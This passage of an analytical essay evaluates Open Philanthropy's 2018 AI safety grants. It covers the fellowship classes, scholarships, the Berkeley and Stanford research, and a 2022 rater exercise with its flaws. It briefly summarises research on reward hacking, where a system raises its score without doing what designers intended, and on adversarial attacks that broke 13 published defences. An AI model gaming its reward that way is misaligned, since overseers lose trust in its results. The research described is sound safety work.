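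A fairer test would compare the fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed selection. There were more than 180 applications for seven places, so several rejected applicants must have been almost as good as the fellows. If the two groups later worked on safety at similar rates, the fellowship probably changed little. Open Philanthropy had the names needed for this comparison but does not appear to have published one.

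### The later classes

Open Philanthropy chose four more classes, bringing the total to 41 fellows and about $9 million.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
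| 2022 | Not published | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The 2021 row uses Good Ventures' figures. Open Philanthropy reports $1,000,000 for four fellows that year but lists five people. The 2022 average is low because the Future of Life Institute, another funder of AI safety research, paid half the cost of five fellows. The 2018 average may be low because some of that class were well into their degrees.

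Selection became much more competitive, with about one applicant in 26 succeeding in 2018 and one in 79 in 2021. The fellows' interests changed too. In the 2022 biographies published by Open Philanthropy, seven of the eleven fellows describe their work in terms of alignment, a word that appears in none of the 2018 biographies. Part of this is probably a change in vocabulary, but people like Lauro Langosco, who named alignment as his main research interest, fit the programme's purpose more obviously than a specialist in poker or optimisation.

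Some fellows in the later classes also had careers that are as hard to assess overall as Brown's. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, later founded the Center for AI Safety, which does research and also campaigns on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Aidan Gomez as a student trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. He had already co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and he soon co-founded Cohere, which sells such models.

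Open Philanthropy's grant list shows no class after 2022, so the programme seems to have stopped taking new fellows. Support lasted up to five years, however, and one member of the 2022 class, Cassidy Laidlaw, deferred until 2023. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced an end, given a reason or published a review. Its description of the 2022 class dropped the earlier promise of one or two gatherings a year but kept the aim of fostering a community. The Future of Life Institute has been more open about its own fellowships, stating in *Fellowships* that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction.

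### The two scholarships

Open Philanthropy intended the scholarships to cover two years of tuition, fees, living costs and travel. The recipients, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, both worked directly on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong thing. Each scholarship cost about $80,000, less than half the average for a 2018 fellow.

Cohen's main results are mathematical. In 2020 he, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described an agent that would have no reason to seek power over the outside world. A human operator sits with the agent's computer in a sealed room and gives it rewards. The agent maximises only its reward in the current episode, which ends as soon as the operator opens the door. Nothing that happens outside can therefore increase that reward, so in the long run the agent gains nothing by causing events there. Cohen and his colleagues proved this under assumptions about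 how the agent learns, but the agent is idealised and would need far too much computation to build.

In a second paper that year, Cohen and Hutter considered an agent that can hand control to a human mentor. The agent keeps several models of the world and judges each option by the worst outcome that any sufficiently plausible model predicts. If every option looks bad, it lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and, if it is pessimistic enough, will very probably avoid being the first to cause a given kind of disaster. This proof also concerns an ideal agent, but it gives a precise sense in which an AI system can be cautious and still useful.

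Krasheninnikov worked on how machines could learn what people want. In 2019 he, Rohin Shah and others described an algorithm that infers people's preferences from the state of a room, since people have usually arranged it to suit themselves before a robot enters. If a vase is still intact where people often walk, for example, they have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The algorithm can therefore learn to avoid breaking the vase without being told. It worked in their experiments in small simulated environments.

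He later helped to define reward hacking, in which a system gets a better score without doing what its designers wanted. Joar Skalse, Krasheninnikov and two colleagues called a score "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the expected score while lowering the expected value of the true goal. They proved in 2022 that if the system can behave in any way, including at random, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as a score that never changes. Designers therefore cannot rely on finding a simplified score that is safe under every possible behaviour.

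The first three of these papers fall within the two years of the scholarships. The 2022 paper came later, so at most the scholarship contributed to it by helping Krasheninnikov stay in the field. Both men did the kind of work Open Philanthropy hoped for, and it was much more clearly about safety than the work done under the fellowship. But it is just as unclear as with the fellowship whether they would have done the work anyway, since Open Philanthropy chose them partly because they already shared its concerns.

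### The Berkeley and Stanford research

Good Ventures records the purpose of the Berkeley grant as "interpretable decision making with generative models". One line of work by Abbeel and Aviv Tamar closely matches this purpose. In a 2020 paper with three co-authors, they presented a planning system that uses generated images. It generates images of situations that could occur in an unfamiliar setting, estimates which of them it could move between, and searches for a chain of images leading from the present situation to the goal. A person can look at the chain to see the system's plan, which is much harder with a network that outputs only movements.

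The match in date, subject and both researchers is not enough to show that Open Philanthropy paid for the paper, because Abbeel ran a large laboratory with many funders. The laboratory's most influential work on generative models in those years was a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Abbeel, which made diffusion models competitive with the best image generators. That paper also fits the three-year, $1,145,000 grant by date and topic, but its listed funders are the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

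The Stanford grant supported research on attacks against machine learning. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers commonly defend a model by training it on such altered pictures. In 2019 Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr showed that this protection does not easily extend to several kinds of alteration at once. They proved that in some simple settings a model can gain resistance to one kind only by losing resistance to another, and they found a similar trade-off in experiments with real image data.

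In 2020, Tramèr and three researchers from other institutions tested 13 published defences. The inventors had mostly tried to attack their own systems and concluded that they were robust. Tramèr's group designed a separate attack for each defence, aimed at its weak points, and got past all 13. The result gave researchers good reason to distrust claims of robustness that rest on standard attacks, and the paper explained how to test a defence properly.

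Tramèr later became a professor at ETH Zurich, where he still works on machine learning security. His two papers are close to what Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage with its $100,000, but again the only evidence linking them to the grant is who wrote them and when. Tramèr was already publishing on these attacks before the grant, and Boneh was one of the best-known researchers in computer security and had other funding. The grant may have let them do more of this work or do it sooner, but they would probably have done some of it anyway.

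## How outside evaluators ranked the grants

Larks, a donor who reviewed AI safety organisations each year on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote an early outside evaluation of several grantees at the end of 2018. Larks compared each organisation's research that year with its budget, which favours groups that publish papers. Ought mostly did not publish papers, and Larks admitted to understanding its work less well than other groups' work. Larks still considered Ought a very valuable project, but one that needed money slightly less than some others.

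Larks decided against giving to AI Impacts that year because it already had enough money to try expanding. It had spent about $90,000 in 2018, so at that rate Open Philanthropy's $100,000 over two years would have covered more than half its costs. Larks also stopped donating to MIRI, which had begun keeping most of its research private, though this was unrelated to the stipends Open Philanthropy had paid for. Most of the fellows' work so far did not seem very relevant to AI safety, but Larks thought it was too early to judge them.

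Larks wrote the final donation decisions in a simple letter code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Sempere took less care to let raters form independent judgments in 2022, when he gave six of them a shared briefing that included some of his own opinions of the grants.

### How the 2022 elicitation worked

Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about both AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants. He asked them to estimate, in hindsight, how many times as much counterfactual value one grant had as another. They were to judge the grant rather than the project, so a grant for excellent work might count for little if another funder would have paid for it.

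Each rater spent about two to three hours on the exercise. After 10 to 30 minutes with the briefing, they had 20 to 40 minutes to estimate the grants in two ways.

One method used an app that showed two grants at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Raters could answer with a range such as "1 to 10", which the app treated as a 90% interval. The app then linked the answers into chains. For example, if A is worth three times B, and B is worth twice C, then A should be worth six times C. Sempere explains in *Utility Tools*, the guide to the app, that it combines the results of every chain that runs steadily up or down the ranking.

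In the other method, which arranged the comparisons in a tree, raters compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with one year of Paul Christiano's work. One rater guessed that a year of his work lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 0.03%. Christiano's work was an odd benchmark for these grants because he had advised Open Philanthropy and sat on Ought's board.

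The raters looked at both sets of results and gave a first best guess. About a month after the initial estimates, they held an hour-long discussion and then divided roughly 100 points among the grants. One rater missed the discussion and read the notes, and another had used only the app.

### The results

Many of the raters attributed most of the value to a single grant, and raters widely considered several of the others close to worthless. This is roughly what one would expect from Karnofsky's policy of backing rare successes, though nine grants are far too few to test it.

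Sempere used rater 4's first best guesses as an example. This rater gave 71 points to Dafoe's research at Oxford and 21.2 to the scholarships for Cohen and Krasheninnikov, and so valued Dafoe's research 3.3 times as highly as the scholarships. The other seven grants got the remaining 7.8 points, although they had received 86% of the money.

These points measure the value of a whole grant, so a funder deciding where to put the next dollar has to divide them by cost. Oxford received about 2.7 times as much money as the two scholarship holders. Rater 4's guesses work out to 16.5 points per $100,000 for Oxford and 13.3 for the scholarships, so Oxford's lead falls to a factor of about 1.2. A lead this small means very little, because Open Philanthropy had only estimated the cost of the scholarships. The seven remaining grants average 0.2 points per $100,000.

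After the discussion, all six raters' intervals overlapped for the first grant in Sempere's table, which is apparently Oxford again. The widest interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000, the narrowest from 48 to 90, and another from −16 to 54. Only values between 48 and 54 fall inside all six, which would give this grant about half the total. But the widest interval would overlap with almost anything, and one rater thought the grant might have done harm.

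It is hard to tell how far the discussion changed the raters' minds, because they accidentally gave means before it and medians after it, and the two can be very different when an estimate is skewed. A reader also found faulty entries that make the combined figures for the fellowship unusable. One rater's median was 35 points, but their interval was listed as 250 to 320. The combined estimate had a lower bound of −73, although no rater had gone below −2.4.

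### How consistent the raters were

Sempere reported that a rater's two methods did not tend to give overlapping intervals for the same grant, but his table shows overlaps in 26 of 45 cases. One rater's intervals overlapped for only three of the nine grants, and another's for eight.

This is still a poor result. Two intervals that both contain the true value must overlap. If each 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, at most about 20% of the pairs should fail to overlap, but 42% did. Most of the raters were probably much less certain than their intervals implied.

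The table below gives the number of overlaps for each grant, alongside a ranking from one rater whose pairwise comparisons Sempere published.

| Grant | Place in one rater's ranking | Raters whose two intervals overlapped (of five) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two scholarships | 1 | 3 |
| Oxford | 2 | 3 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 3 | 4 |
| AI Impacts | 4 | 3 |
| Ought | 5 | 2 |
| MIRI | 6 | 3 |
| UC Berkeley | 7 | 4 |
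| Wilson Center | 8 | 3 |
| Stanford | 9 | 1 |

The published file contains 20 comparisons, and some of them conflict badly. The rater judged the scholarships to be worth about 2.5 times as much as the AI Impacts grant. But the rater also valued the Oxford grant at 39.7 times the AI Impacts grant, and the scholarships at 2.87 times the Oxford grant. Together, those two ratios imply that the scholarships are worth about 114 times as much as the AI Impacts grant, which is 45 times the direct estimate.

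Part of the conflict comes from averaging very wide ranges. The rater wrote that the scholarships were worth "0.01 to 10" times as much as Oxford. The software treats this range as a skewed distribution with a median of about 0.3, which implies that Oxford was probably the better grant, but a small chance of a very high value pulls the mean up to 2.87. With medians throughout, the scholarships are worth about 2.2 times as much as AI Impacts when the two are compared directly, and about 14 times as much when they are compared through Oxford. This reduces the conflict from 45-fold to about sixfold and moves Oxford ahead of the scholarships.

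The problem gets worse as the chains get longer. When the software combined this rater's comparisons, the mean score for the scholarships was about 1.5 million, more than four times the top of the scholarships' 90% interval, presumably because a few extreme chains had pulled it up. One participant later admitted they had no good intuition for how several such ranges would combine and were very surprised by the totals.

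The method also failed when raters gave negative values, which Sempere had not considered. He combined estimates with the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. This works for positive multiples, but 4 and −9 multiply to −36, which has no real square root. Sempere wrote that negative values "wrought havoc" with the combined estimates. Even a single comparison is confusing if one grant did harm, since "twice as valuable" as a harmful grant would naturally mean twice as harmful. This flaw is especially serious for AI policy grants, where Open Philanthropy itself worried about doing harm.

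The rater's written reasons also show how little time there was to check facts. Open Philanthropy had kept renewing its support for the Wilson Center's seminars, but the rater marked the center down because it "seems to not be running the AI Policy Seminar Series anymore", and took this as a sign that the seminars had not been a great success. Correcting this mistake removes the rater's main reason for the low ranking, though it might not have raised the score much, because there is little evidence of the seminars' effect. Other reasons were brief impressions, such as "at least Ought is trying", which the rater gave for preferring Ought to the Berkeley and Stanford grants.

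### What the agreement is worth

Sempere considered the raters' agreement after the discussion a weak but positive sign of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions should not keep disagreeing. On this view, the raters may have converged because they shared what they knew, but he acknowledged that social pressure could have produced the same result.

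The shared briefing is another possible cause. Some raters complained that it contained subjective opinions, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not particularly worried, because he had written the briefing in good faith and forecasters also anchor on base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A reader objected that forecasters should find their own base rate, and that Sempere naturally thought the anchor was accurate because the opinions were his own. The objection is a good one, because if six people start from the same person's opinions, their later agreement is partly agreement with him. Sempere said that if he repeated the experiment, he would probably stick more closely to facts or put his opinions in a separate document for raters to read after making their own estimates.

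The final format, in which raters divided 100 points among nine grants, may also have made them appear to agree more than they did. In the published comparisons, one rater valued the fellowship at about 660 times the Stanford grant. A grant that far behind gets a fraction of a point out of 100, and a rater who valued it at a tenth as much would give it almost the same score. The participant who was surprised by the totals also thought the raters converged mostly because they used common sense and moved points between grants, and not at all because of the pairwise comparisons.

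The raters may have been estimating different quantities. Sempere could not remember whether he had specified actual or expected values, and he thought this might explain why many intervals were so narrow. One reader gave the example of a research direction with an 80% chance of being useless. A rater could multiply its value by 0.2 or give a wide distribution with most of the probability near zero. The reader would have preferred single numbers for expected value. Sempere replied that distributions can expose disagreements that single numbers hide, and can show how valuable more information would be. Distributions can do this only if all raters use them in the same way, which these raters probably did not.

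Sempere suggested a better test of accuracy: having a separate group, or one person with good judgement, rate the grants independently. Nobody appears to have done this or published any later re-rating of the nine grants. One participant called the results "clearly mediocre" but a reasonable basis for better work, and recommended collecting far more data first. For a programme that funded ten people, for example, evaluators would ideally have a table of everything those people produced, with comments from others in their field.

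### Sempere's alternative, applied to Dafoe's group

The experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that rating them all this way would take the equivalent of half to two full-time jobs. He thought this was affordable and might suit minor decisions or grants that nobody had evaluated. For important decisions, he recommended modelling the steps from a grant to its final effect and putting a number on each.

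He tried this for GovAI, Dafoe's former group. He assumed a 12% chance that before 2030 someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If so, he gave a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and in that case a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He then supposed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, and concluded that it reduced existential risk by about 0.081%.

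The arithmetic is wrong, because 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 is 0.00162, or 0.16%, which is twice the stated figure. Sempere seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%, which would be correct only if GovAI had raised the chance by 5% in relative terms, from 50% to 52.5%.

Sempere also made a version with ranges instead of single numbers, including 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect on the outcome. He reported a result of 0.52%, but multiplying the ranges gives a mean of about 0.052%, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. He then put a dollar value on GovAI's effect using researcher Linch Zhang's estimate that funders should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01%. He used a reduction of 0.72%, which matches neither of his earlier results, and got $7.2 billion to $72 billion. At 0.052%, the value would be $520 million to $5.2 billion.

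These mistakes do not overturn his conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity if the assumptions are right. Even $520 million is more than 1,000 times the 2018 grant, although the estimate covers all of GovAI's work, not just one grant's share. The weak point is the assumed gain of five percentage points. Sempere based it mostly on Dafoe's senior position at DeepMind, which gave Dafoe a chance to influence decisions but does not show which decisions changed. Sempere thought a better estimate could be anywhere from less than half a point to more than five.

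A reader who commented on a draft found the estimate too optimistic and also objected that it left out field-building, meaning training and encouraging other people to work on AI governance, which the reader considered GovAI's most important contribution. Sempere replied that he had already allowed a wide range for the five-point gain and that the rough estimate was still meaningful. This does not really answer the objection. A wide range can make room for a missing effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect is, and a model of GovAI that leaves out its main activity is little help in deciding whether to fund more of its work.

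Sempere wrote down each step of the calculation, so anyone can find the errors and put in different numbers, which nobody can do with rater 4's 71 points.

### An earlier exercise and a newer method

An experiment six months earlier had given Sempere reason to expect inconsistent answers. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes how six researchers compared 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Four of the six also took part in the grants experiment.

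The researchers broadly agreed on the order of the documents but not on how far apart they were. One rated their top document about 100,000 times as valuable as their bottom one, while another put the ratio at several trillion. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's step-by-step comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when the researcher compared the two directly, the ratio was 33. Even a researcher who was trying to be consistent gave the same pair a ratio of 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

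Sempere had hoped that combining the answers would produce a trustworthy common estimate, but became more sceptical when he saw them. He suggested that participants make their own estimates consistent before discussing them with others. He also guessed that professional funders would be just as inconsistent, though he did not test any. If he was right, the raters' mistakes are no reason to assume that Open Philanthropy compared grants better than they did.

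In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, forecast whether each of 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July would achieve a specific result by the end of 2028. It did this to try to avoid judging the proposals' value directly. The result to be achieved was generally that someone outside the project would take a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. The tool made three forecasts for each proposal, assuming a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it.

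The tool estimated that without the donation, ControlAI, a campaign group, had a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States listed on its statements. The full $1 million raised that estimate to 70%. For the research group Timaeus, $589,000 raised the estimated chance that two outside safety groups would use or extend its methods only from 46% to 49%. AI Safety Camp gained 10 percentage points from $50,000, or 20 points per $100,000, compared with about 3 for ControlAI.

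This method addresses counterfactual value more directly than Sempere's, because it compares the same project with and without the donor's money and allows for other donors stepping in. In 2028, people can check whether each result happened, though not what would have happened at a different level of funding. But the results are not equally valuable, so readers cannot use the forecasts to rank the proposals by how much good they would do. FutureSearch also left out projects that did not suit its question, such as shared community resources. The fellowship and MIRI's stipends would have been similarly awkward to include, because they mainly trained people. None of the 18 proposals came from a 2018 grantee.
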